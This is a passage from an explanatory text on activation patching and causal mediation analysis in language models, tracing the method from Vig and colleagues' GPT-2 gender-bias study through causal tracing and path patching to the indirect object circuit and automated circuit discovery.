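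The other 96% of neurons may also affect the ratio, even though 4% are enough to match the full effect. Some neurons raise the ratio and others lower it, so a well-chosen subset can have a larger effect than the whole. Yan and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small with a top-k search over MLP outputs, excluding the embedding. The effect was 85 with up to 5% of these neurons, 127 with up to 10%, and 141 with up to 15%. The total effect is 112, so the match here comes somewhere between 5 and 10%, and the larger sets exceed it.

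They also developed a search that finds sets of neurons with much larger effects. It gives each neuron an adjustable setting between its original and counterfactual values. Gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks, adjusts all the settings together to increase the effect, while a penalty pushes each setting towards one of the two values and keeps the number of changed neurons small. With up to 15% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, the effect reached 8,655, about 77 times the total effect. In GPT-2 medium, 5% of the neurons gave an effect of 68 million.

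Such values are possible because the ratio of two probabilities has no upper limit, and the search can raise it by driving the probability of one pronoun towards zero. They far exceed the effect of the word "man" on the prediction, and they come from mixtures of two runs that no real sentence would produce. Matching the full effect is therefore weak evidence that a set contains the neurons responsible for the bias, because very different sets can do so. In GPT-2 medium, the gradient search favoured neurons in the first layer, while top-k relied more on later ones.

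Vig and colleagues also tried a gender-neutral version of the experiment, in which "person" replaces the profession and the outcome is the probability of "they". The total effect in GPT-2 small was 7.5, compared with 112.3 for the binary version. The influential neurons were also more scattered, with only about 30 of the 100 largest effects coming from neurons in the embedding or the first layer. The group took this as evidence that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

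The test does not fully support that conclusion. "Person" does not imply "they" in the way that "man" implies "he", so the counterfactual prompt is a much weaker stimulus. GPT-2 may also use "they" for several people, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes". Vig and colleagues note this second problem and report the neutral results separately because of it.

### Attention heads at the pronoun

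GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. To test one of them on the nurse and farmer example, Vig and colleagues ran the model on the prompt ending in "he" and stored the head's attention weights. They then inserted these weights into the run on the prompt ending in "she", so that the head distributed its attention as it would after "he".

In this experiment, replacing a head's attention weights is close to replacing its output. The two prompts differ only in the last word, a pronoun, so the head's values at all earlier words are the same in both runs. The experiment captures changes in how much the head attends to each word, but misses any change in the value at the pronoun.

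A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. The same pattern appeared in every size of GPT-2 and in both datasets, but not in the model with random weights. The three strongest heads in GPT-2 small on Winobias were 5-8, 5-10 and 4-6, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.

Plots of the attention weights suggest that these heads play different roles. Head 5-10 attends to the person who fits the stereotype (the nurse after "she" and the farmer after "he"). Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that person, where earlier heads may have copied information about the person. Head 4-6 attends to the person who goes against the stereotype.

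The role of head 5-10 has some independent support. Jesse Vig linked it to coreference in 2019 by looking at attention patterns, before anyone had tested its effect on the output. But the evidence for all three roles is mostly visual. Vig and colleagues plotted the ten Winobias prompts with the largest total effects, and the attention in these roughly followed the pattern. They did not measure how often the pattern holds across the dataset, and later studies with other prompts identified different heads.

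Finding the smallest group of heads that produces the full effect is harder than ranking single heads, because there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten heads out of 144. A top-k search needs only 144 tests for each prompt, but it ignores overlap. If two heads do the same job, both can rank highly even though the second adds little to the first.

Vig and colleagues therefore also used a greedy search. It starts with the strongest head, tests each remaining head alongside it, and keeps the best addition. It repeats this with the enlarged group. Choosing ten heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 tests.

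A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result when adding a component never lowers the total and each component adds less as the group grows. Neither condition holds strictly for GPT-2's heads, so Vig and colleagues could not be sure how close their groups came to the best ones.

On Winobias, replacing the weights of ten heads had the same effect as replacing those of all 144. The first six heads the greedy search chose were in layers 4 and 5. The share required was similar in DistilGPT2 and the medium and large models, between 6 and 8%, while on Winogender 4 or 5% was enough.

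As with the neurons, this result depends on components with opposing effects. Many heads reduce the indirect effect, so the contributions of the other 134 heads must roughly cancel once the ten are in place. Yan and colleagues estimate that about half of the heads or neurons in each model they tested raise the measure and half lower it. When they ran a greedy search on GPT-2 small with all 44 Winogender prompts, 40% of the heads together had an effect of 0.050, which is larger than the total effect of changing the pronoun on the same prompts (0.040).

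One of the NeurIPS reviewers also pointed out that testing every component of a large model, let alone every pair, takes a great deal of computation, but added that any such method might have this problem. Even on GPT-2 medium, a model of modest size, Yan and colleagues needed about 8 minutes for top-k and almost 17 hours for a greedy search that selected 40% of the heads, using Winobias. Vig and colleagues found that a greedy search over neurons needed too much computation to run.

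### Other models and the question of use

Another reviewer asked for tests on other architectures, because the assumptions behind the method are hard to check using only one. The longer version includes experiments on five more kinds of model. Transformer-XL and XLNet predict text one token at a time, as GPT-2 does. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are masked models, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

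In Transformer-XL and XLNet, a few heads again accounted for much of the indirect effect on Winobias. The neuron results generalized less well. None of the five other models had GPT-2's steep drop in effect after the embedding. In most of them the effect declined gradually, and in Transformer-XL it rose through the first third of the layers. The concentration of influential neurons at the start of the network may therefore be particular to GPT-2. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for these differences between models.

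The masked models gave mixed results, partly because there is no single way to calculate the probability they assign to a continuation such as "was caring". To score "was", an experimenter can leave "caring" visible, hide it, or cut the text off before it. Vig and colleagues tried these three options with and without the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, giving six scoring methods. In the large version of BERT, the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method. A few heads stood out under one method but not under another. A claim that bias is sparse in BERT would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scoring method.

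Vig and colleagues report that larger versions of a model generally have larger total effects in these families too, but their results only partly support this. On the Professions dataset, the effect falls from 3.7 in the base version of BERT to 1.8 in the large version, and from 29.6 to 1.8 in RoBERTa. Even on Winobias, the large version of RoBERTa has about half the effect of the base version under one of the six scoring methods.

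The group also listed limits that apply to every model they tested. A small set of constructed templates cannot cover all the ways a language expresses gender bias. All the prompts were in English, and the binary setup does not transfer easily to languages with grammatical gender. In the NeurIPS paper, they warn that the findings "may lead researchers down the wrong path" where the conclusions fail to generalise.

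A third reviewer asked whether the findings could guide the design of better models or help to build one without bias, and why these particular heads mattered. Vig and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards removing bias and propose using it to decide where in a model to intervene, but they did not test whether altering the selected neurons or heads makes GPT-2 less biased on new text. Copying activations from the "man" run shows that some neurons can change the pronoun after "nurse", but a developer would need a permanent change that works without a second prompt and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

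## How causal mediation became activation patching

The procedure that Vig and colleagues used to measure indirect effects works for any behaviour that an experimenter can test with two matching prompts and measure with one number, not only gender bias. Researchers have since used it to study how language models recall facts, compare numbers and complete computer code. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard technique and cite the 2020 study as a source. But later researchers changed several parts of the procedure, and a second group arrived at much the same operation from a different theory at almost the same time as Vig and colleagues.

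### The algorithm

An experimenter who wants to patch one component needs an original prompt, a counterfactual prompt with the same number of tokens, and a measure that turns the model's prediction into a single number. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the measure.
3. Run the model on the original prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one. The later layers compute their values as usual.
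4. Record the measure again and subtract the result of step 2.

The experimenter repeats only the last two steps for each additional component, since the first run can store every activation. Testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts takes 146 runs.

The result is an indirect effect. In the notation of the drug example, let 0 stand for the original text, 1 for the counterfactual text, and Z for the component's activation. Step 2 gives Y(0, Z(0)) and step 3 gives Y(0, Z(1)), so

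patching effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

which is Pearl's natural indirect effect for a single pair of prompts. Vig and colleagues computed the same difference and then divided it by Y(0, Z(0)).

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can reveal the components that deal with the two politicians, but not those that make the model predict the name of a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, patching between "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" misses whatever makes GPT-2 predict a pronoun there. Setting a component to zero is less selective, since it can change the output if the component does anything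 useful for the sentence.

The experimenter can use this selectivity to choose what to trace. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt shows where it stores the language.

### Noising and denoising

In the four steps above, the model runs on the original prompt and receives an activation from the counterfactual run, which researchers call noising. Denoising is the reverse: the model runs on the counterfactual prompt and receives an activation from the original run. The terms come from calling the original prompt "clean" and the counterfactual prompt "corrupted". Those labels suit questions with one right answer better than they suit gender bias, since "The man said that" is not a damaged version of the original prompt.

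According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the model's behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. Suppose two attention heads each carry the association between "nurse" and "she" to the last token, and either head alone is enough to produce "she". Noising one head changes nothing, because the other still carries the association, but denoising one head in the run on "man" restores "she". If the model instead needs both heads, noising either one removes "she", and denoising only one does not restore it.

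The order of the components also affects which ones patching identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the counterfactual, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its stored value already reflects what the head and embeddings contributed, so an experimenter who used only denoising would miss those earlier components.

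Mediation analysis has a place for both directions. The denoising run produces Y(1, Z(0)), which is the run that Vig and colleagues needed for the direct effect. Compared with the unpatched run on the counterfactual prompt, it gives

denoising effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(1, Z(1))

This equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect, apart from its sign. Some statisticians call that difference the natural indirect effect. Noising and denoising therefore correspond to the two definitions of an indirect effect. Their results are equal and opposite when the component contributes the same amount in both texts, as aspirin did in the invented table. Otherwise, the results can differ in size.

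### Interchange interventions

Vig and colleagues posted their study in April 2020. That month, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts also posted a paper on how neural networks represent entailment and negation. Heimersheim and Nanda list this paper among the early uses of activation patching. Geiger and other co-authors followed it with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* in June 2021. In this line of work, the swap is an "interchange intervention", the text that the model reads is the "base", and the text that supplies the activation is the "source".

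Causal abstraction uses the same operation as the gender study, but its purpose is to test a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network has learned. Suppose a network can add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first adds two of them and stores their sum in a certain group of neurons. The researcher runs it on 4 + 5 + 6 and copies those neurons' values into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either sum. Mueller and colleagues describe this as a check on whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way. Researchers usually score it by interchange intervention accuracy, which in this example would be the share of pairs of sums for which the network gives the predicted answer.

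Vig and colleagues measured how far each component moved the pronoun ratio without first hypothesising what algorithm the model used. They looked at attention patterns only afterwards, for clues to what the heads were doing. Mediation analysis suits a researcher who doesn't yet know where to look, but it provides weaker evidence about what a component computes. It is compatible with testing a hypothesised algorithm, since it is formally the special case in which that algorithm is a three-variable chain from input to mediator to output.

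Also in June 2021, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues published a more direct continuation of the gender study, applying mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement. Three of the six authors (Sebastian Gehrmann, Stuart Shieber and Yonatan Belinkov) had worked on the 2020 study.

### Causal tracing

Belinkov also co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a study of where a model stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model predicts "Seattle". To find the activations responsible, the group used a procedure they named causal tracing. They cited the gender study for the point that mediation analysis is a natural fit for this kind of problem.

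Causal tracing uses three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the experimenter stores all its activations. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses some of the information about it and will probably give a wrong answer. The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter restores one activation, at one layer and token, to its value from the clean run. With P for the probability of the correct answer, the two effects are

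total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one activation restored) − P(corrupted)

This is denoising. Meng and colleagues treat the corrupted run as the untreated condition, so their indirect effect also fits Pearl's definition.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the prediction is computed from that position. The new finding was the influence of the middle layers at the last subject token, where MLP outputs had effects of up to 6.6 points,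 compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs by freezing them at the subject's last token in their corrupted state and repeating the restorations. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention modules did not produce this difference. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve properties of the subject, which attention then carries to the end of the prompt, and they used this result to choose where to edit facts in the model's weights.

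Meng and colleagues also considered the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative. They wrote that Vig and colleagues had found the same. Later work on patching mostly reports the effect of replacing an activation, without a separate figure for the direct effect.

### One operation, several names

The name "activation patching" was in use by November 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people receives something. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". The introduction lists activation patching as one of the paper's tools without explaining it. The researchers evidently expected some readers to recognise the name, so it is probably older than the paper.

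Who coined it is unclear, and it took time to settle. Neel Nanda, a researcher who helped to popularise the technique, proposed a set of definitions in *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023), while admitting to not following them consistently. In that scheme, "activation patching" covers both directions, "causal tracing" means only denoising, and "resample ablation" means only noising. The main terms compare as follows:

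| Name | What the model reads | Source of the inserted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | a base text | a source text |
| Causal tracing, as in Meng and colleagues | the original prompt with noise added to the subject | the original prompt |
| Causal tracing, as in *How to Think About Activation Patching* | the counterfactual prompt | the original prompt |
| Resample ablation | the original prompt | the counterfactual prompt |
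| Activation patching | either prompt | the other prompt |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term "causal tracing" because it has two meanings. They also list "causal mediation analysis" as a more general name for patching. That name can mislead readers with a background in statistics, where most of the work in a mediation analysis is estimating effects that nobody can observe.

### Did patching come from the gender study?

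Mueller and colleagues give the gender study a central place in the history of the field. They trace interventions on neurons to work from 2017 to 2019 and say that Vig and colleagues popularized these techniques in 2020. They also say that the idea of locating behaviours in specific components became "foundational". They credit Vig and colleagues with influence, which is a weaker claim than saying they invented the swap.

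The people who wrote the survey are not neutral on this point, since Belinkov also worked on the gender study, Aaron Mueller on the agreement study, and David Bau on causal tracing. But researchers outside this group give the same credit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues, none of whom worked on the gender study, write that path patching, their more selective version of activation patching, generalises the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues introduced to language models. Zhang and Nanda call activation patching a variant of causal mediation analysis and cite the gender study together with Pearl's 2001 paper when they explain the procedure.

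The descent of causal tracing and path patching from causal mediation analysis is well documented, although citations don't establish whether researchers learned the operation from a paper or found the paper afterwards. For interchange interventions, the only link is a resemblance. Vig's and Geiger's groups posted their papers in the same month, so they are unlikely to have copied from each other. When Vig and colleagues reviewed causal work on language models, they discussed three other studies but didn't mention Geiger's. Heimersheim and Nanda's list of variants also includes a paper by Paul Soulos and colleagues from October 2019, six months before either paper. Later authors treat "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as synonyms because the operations match, but that isn't evidence of a shared history.

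It is safest to say that Vig and colleagues gave the swap a statistical interpretation, applied it systematically to the neurons and attention heads of a large language model, and influenced at least two later methods. Researchers working on causal abstraction would probably have developed activation patching without them.

### What changed after 2020

Even the studies that cite the gender study altered its procedure considerably:

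| | Gender study | Causal tracing | *Interpretability in the Wild* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | one word replaced | noise added to the subject | all names replaced by random ones |
| Parts patched | neurons and attention weights | residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs | outputs of attention heads |
| Tokens | the profession, or the final pronoun | every token in turn | selected tokens |
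| Direction | noising | denoising | noising |
| Measure | ratio of two probabilities | probability of the correct answer | logit difference |

Replacing a head's output also captures the values the head retrieves, which replacing its attention weights does not. Replacing the weights was a close substitute in the gender study only because the prompts in each pair were identical except for the last word.

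The choice of token also affects the result. Vig and colleagues replaced neuron activations only at the profession word, which left out copies of the same information at later words. Meng and colleagues tested every combination of layer and token, and found that the important activations shift from the subject in the middle layers to the end of the prompt in the last layers. In their experiments on names, Zhang and Nanda replaced a head's output at all tokens at once, which catches every copy but doesn't show where in the sentence the head acts.

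### From a ratio to a logit difference

The change of measure is smaller than it looks. Softmax computes the probability of a token by raising e to the power of its logit and dividing by a sum S over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities from the same run, S cancels:

y = p(he) / p(she) = e^logit(he) / e^logit(she)

log y = logit(he) − logit(she)

The logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio that Vig and colleagues used. For "The nurse said that" it is log(3.1 / 22.4) ≈ −1.98, and for "The man said that" it is log(31.5 / 2.4) ≈ 2.57. An unbiased model, with a ratio of 1, would have a logit difference of 0. The change from "nurse" to "man" adds about 4.55, and the two ways of stating an effect are related by

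proportional effect = e^(change in logit difference) − 1

For a single pair of prompts, both measures rank components in the same order, but the effects look very different in size. The invented neuron from the earlier example raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21. Its proportional effect of 0.5 is about half a percent of the total effect of 92.6. In logits, its effect is log(0.21 / 0.14) ≈ 0.41, or 9% of the total.

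Averaging over prompts can make the logit difference and the proportional effect rank components in opposite orders. Suppose one component adds 1 to the logit difference on each of ten prompts, while another adds 4 on one prompt and nothing on the other nine. The first has the larger average effect on the logit difference (1 against 0.4), but the second has the larger average proportional effect (5.4 against 1.7) because of that one prompt. The logit difference also avoids the asymmetry of the proportional scale, since multiplying the probability ratio by ten adds 2.3 and dividing it by ten subtracts 2.3.

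Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because they match the way contributions add up in the residual stream. If h is the final stream and u(he) and u(she) are the vectors that the model compares it with to compute the two logits, then

logit(he) − logit(she) = (u(he) − u(she)) · h

If layer normalisation is ignored, each component's output adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on a token's probability also depends on the other components' outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

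A logit difference also excludes the effects of components that raise both candidates equally. Zhang and Nanda's example is a head that makes all names more likely, which matters for the sentence about Mary and John but doesn't help the model choose between them. The 2020 ratio already had this advantage, since equal increases cancel in it too. Meng and colleagues lost this advantage when they measured the probability of one answer.

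Nanda and Heimersheim both warn that logit differences can also mislead, because a patch can change them simply by breaking the model. If replacing an activation left GPT-2 unable to distinguish between "he" and "she" after "nurse", the logit difference would rise from −1.98 to 0. That would be 43% of the total effect, although the patch would have added no information about men. Checking the two logits separately helps to detect such cases, since patching a component that carries the information should raise the logit for "he" as well as lower the logit for "she".

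Vig and colleagues tried several other measures and reported that their results were robust to the choice. Two came from research on individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar individuals alike. Here the "individuals" are the two sentences, and the unfairness is the distance between the model's predictions for them. Rescaling the two pronouns' probabilities to sum to 1 gives "he" 12% after "nurse" and 93% after "man", so the total variation distance is 0.81. A distance is never negative, so it can't distinguish a neuron that makes "he" more likely from one that makes "she" more likely. All these alternatives compare the same two pronouns, which may be why they made little difference.

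### How much the choices matter

Zhang and Nanda repeated published patching experiments with different measures and ways of corrupting the input, to test what happens when researchers make less similar choices. They believed theirs was the first systematic study of this kind.

The study's clearest example of a failing measure is probability in the task with Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had found two heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing a name, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. The corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Their threshold for detection was a drop of 2.7 points, and the missed head caused a drop of 2.2.

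The same limit would apply to pronouns. After "The man said that", the probability of "she" is 2.4%, so a denoising experiment that measured only this probability could hardly detect a component that suppresses "she". The logit difference could still reveal the suppression because it has no lower bound.

To compare ways of corrupting the input, they returned to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the subject with noise, they saw the peak in the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had reported. Across different numbers of restored layers, this peak was two to five times as high as when they replaced the subject.

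Part of the peak also came from restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done for MLPs. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and restored one layer at a time, the peak was fairly weak, and the summed effects of neighbouring layers had a lower maximum than the effect of restoring them together. The original results therefore describe groups of layers better than single layers.

The choice of measure affected the other half of the finding, which concerned the subject's last token. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the effects at that token summed to 1.74 times those at the subject's middle tokens. With logit difference as the measure instead, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect. This weakens the claim that the model recalls facts specifically at the last token, though the sample was small and GPT-2 XL answered only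 49% of the prompts correctly.

It is less certain why noise gives different results. Zhang and Nanda suspect that it puts the model into states that never occur with real text, and they found some evidence for this in the heads that copy the correct name to the output. On normal sentences, these heads direct 58% of their attention to that name. When they replaced a name, the heads behaved the same way with the two names switched. Adding noise instead split the heads' attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides them brought back the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

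Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and using noise when no suitable replacement exists. They do not dismiss the results obtained with noise as illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks they found a sharper peak with replaced tokens. By 2024, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers had largely stopped using noise. One problem was that the model could still recover the right answer when the noise was only slightly weaker than the level Meng and colleagues had chosen, although they had described their results as robust to different noise settings.

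On both points, the recommended practice resembles that of Vig and colleagues, who replaced a word with another real word and compared two candidate answers.

Researchers who use a matched pair of real sentences must still choose which words to replace. In the sentence about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy the answer when they changed the second mention of John. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every combination of methods found all three of these heads. They suggest trying several replacements, because each one traces different information through the model. In 2026, Mueller and colleagues similarly treated inserting values from another text, inserting a constant and adding noise as conceptually distinct operations that reveal different kinds of components. A list of neurons or heads important for gender bias is therefore incomplete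 without the counterfactual prompts used to find them.

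## From important components to circuits

Vig and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on Winobias, and heads 4-6, 5-8 and 5-10 ranked highest. Head 4-6 is one layer below the other two, so they can read what it writes to the residual stream, but the ranking doesn't show whether they do. Head 4-6 might affect the prediction by itself, or only by changing where the later heads attend.

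Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same when an experimenter patches one component at a time. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens its effect. Patching either component changes the output in both cases, but disabling B would eliminate A's influence only in the first.

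### Nodes, edges and faithfulness

To describe how information moves between components, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one component to another that reads its output. Since every component adds to the same residual stream, edges also connect distant layers. Researchers usually count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, because another head may influence only one of them. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the embedding and the output) and, according to *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), 32,491 edges.

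A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. To test a proposed circuit, an experimenter disables everything outside it, often by patching in activations from counterfactual prompts, and checks how much of the behaviour is left. This is the circuit's faithfulness. A common formula is

faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(counterfactual)) / (L(model) − L(counterfactual))

where L is a measure such as the logit difference. L(model) and L(counterfactual) are the full model's values on the original and counterfactual prompts, and L(circuit) is the value on the original prompts with only the circuit intact. For "The nurse said that", the full model's logit difference is −1.98, and for "The man said that" it is 2.57. A circuit that gave −1.0 on the nurse prompt would have a faithfulness of −3.57 / −4.55, or about 78%.

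### Path-specific effects

Vig and colleagues ended their study by naming path-specific effects as a promising way to identify the exact mechanisms behind a bias. They also suggested that developers might discourage a model from forming biased paths during training.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates the idea with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. A researcher who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly cannot test this with the natural direct or indirect effect, and must instead imagine patients who take AZT and suffer its complications, but whose survival responds to the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Comparing AZT's effect in this imagined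 case with its total effect shows what the edge from antibiotics to survival contributes.

To measure a path-specific effect, the researcher chooses which edges to block. A blocked edge carries the value it would have had without the treatment, and all other edges work as usual. The natural direct effect is the special case in which only the direct edge from treatment to outcome is open, and the natural indirect effect is the one in which only that edge is blocked.

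Even experiments on patients cannot answer the AZT question, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Blood pressure caused the same problem in the earlier drug example. Stored activations remove this problem in a neural network.

Path patching is an operation of this kind. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure how one attention head affects a later component without the help of other heads:

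1. Run the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the first head's output taken from the counterfactual run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the later component receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the later component's input to the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the output.

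*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and showed that it computes a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

A tiny invented network shows the difference from ordinary patching. Its input is a number x. The first component adds 3x to the stream, and the second reads the stream and adds its square. For x = 1 the stream is 4 after the first component, and the output is 4 + 4² = 20. In the counterfactual run x is 2, so the first component writes 6 instead of 3. The experimenter can send this 6 to different places:

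| Where the 6 goes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| everywhere, as in ordinary patching | 7 + 7² = 56 | 36 |
| only to the second component | 4 + 7² = 53 | 33 |
| only to the output | 7 + 4² = 23 | 3 |

Ordinary patching gives the first component an effect of 36. Path patching shows that nearly all of it passes through the second component.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule for finding it is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The counterfactual sentences used three different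 random names instead of repeating one.

The group worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits. They found three heads, 9-6, 9-9 and 10-0, that strongly supported the right name. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it. To check the copying, the group took the residual stream at a name and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

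They then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the paths into the name movers' queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. With these four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Another round, on the values that the four heads read, led to heads that detect the repeated name. In the end the circuit had 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Where the heads act | What they do |
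|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | give a similar signal, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | the last word | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | the last word | copy "Mary" to the prediction |
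| Negative name movers | the last word | lower the scores of names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | the last word | copy "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

Tracing the connections also showed what information passes between the heads. The S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more. When the group patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences instead had a different name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much.

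This is much stronger evidence about what heads do than the attention plots in the gender study. But the circuit covers only attention. Wang and colleagues did not trace the role of the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first.

The labels can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. Induction heads usually continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they help to predict "athan". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses this mark to find what followed "N" last time. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a small two-layer model, its paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's errors. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, and dropping some that seemed unnecessary, raised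 this to 48.6%.

### Backup heads

The three name movers seemed to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues disabled them all at once to check for further copies. Setting outputs to zero had given noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over the sentences with random names. This removes the particular name but keeps what the sentences have in common. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

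Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over. The researchers kept the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the others had more varied attention patterns. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

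Backups distort any ranking based on patching one component at a time, because they look unimportant themselves and make the main heads look less important by compensating for them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another case in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, which would leave the main component's effect visible but much too small. The gender study's greedy search had a better chance of finding backups than its top-k search, which scored each head alone and could easily miss them.

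Redundancy also weakens faithfulness as a test. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness even though it leaves out heads that the model can use.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are disabled in both. The simpler circuit fails this test when the name movers are disabled, because the full model has backups and the circuit does not. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers disabled random sets of heads or whole groups of them. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is still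 missing some of the mechanism.

The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. Since the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

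### Pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still has to choose the task, the prompts, the measure and how finely to divide the model. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole graph, G, as the current circuit, H.
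2. At each node, try removing one incoming edge by giving it the value from the counterfactual run.
3. Compare the circuit's predictions with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

The condition for removing an edge is therefore

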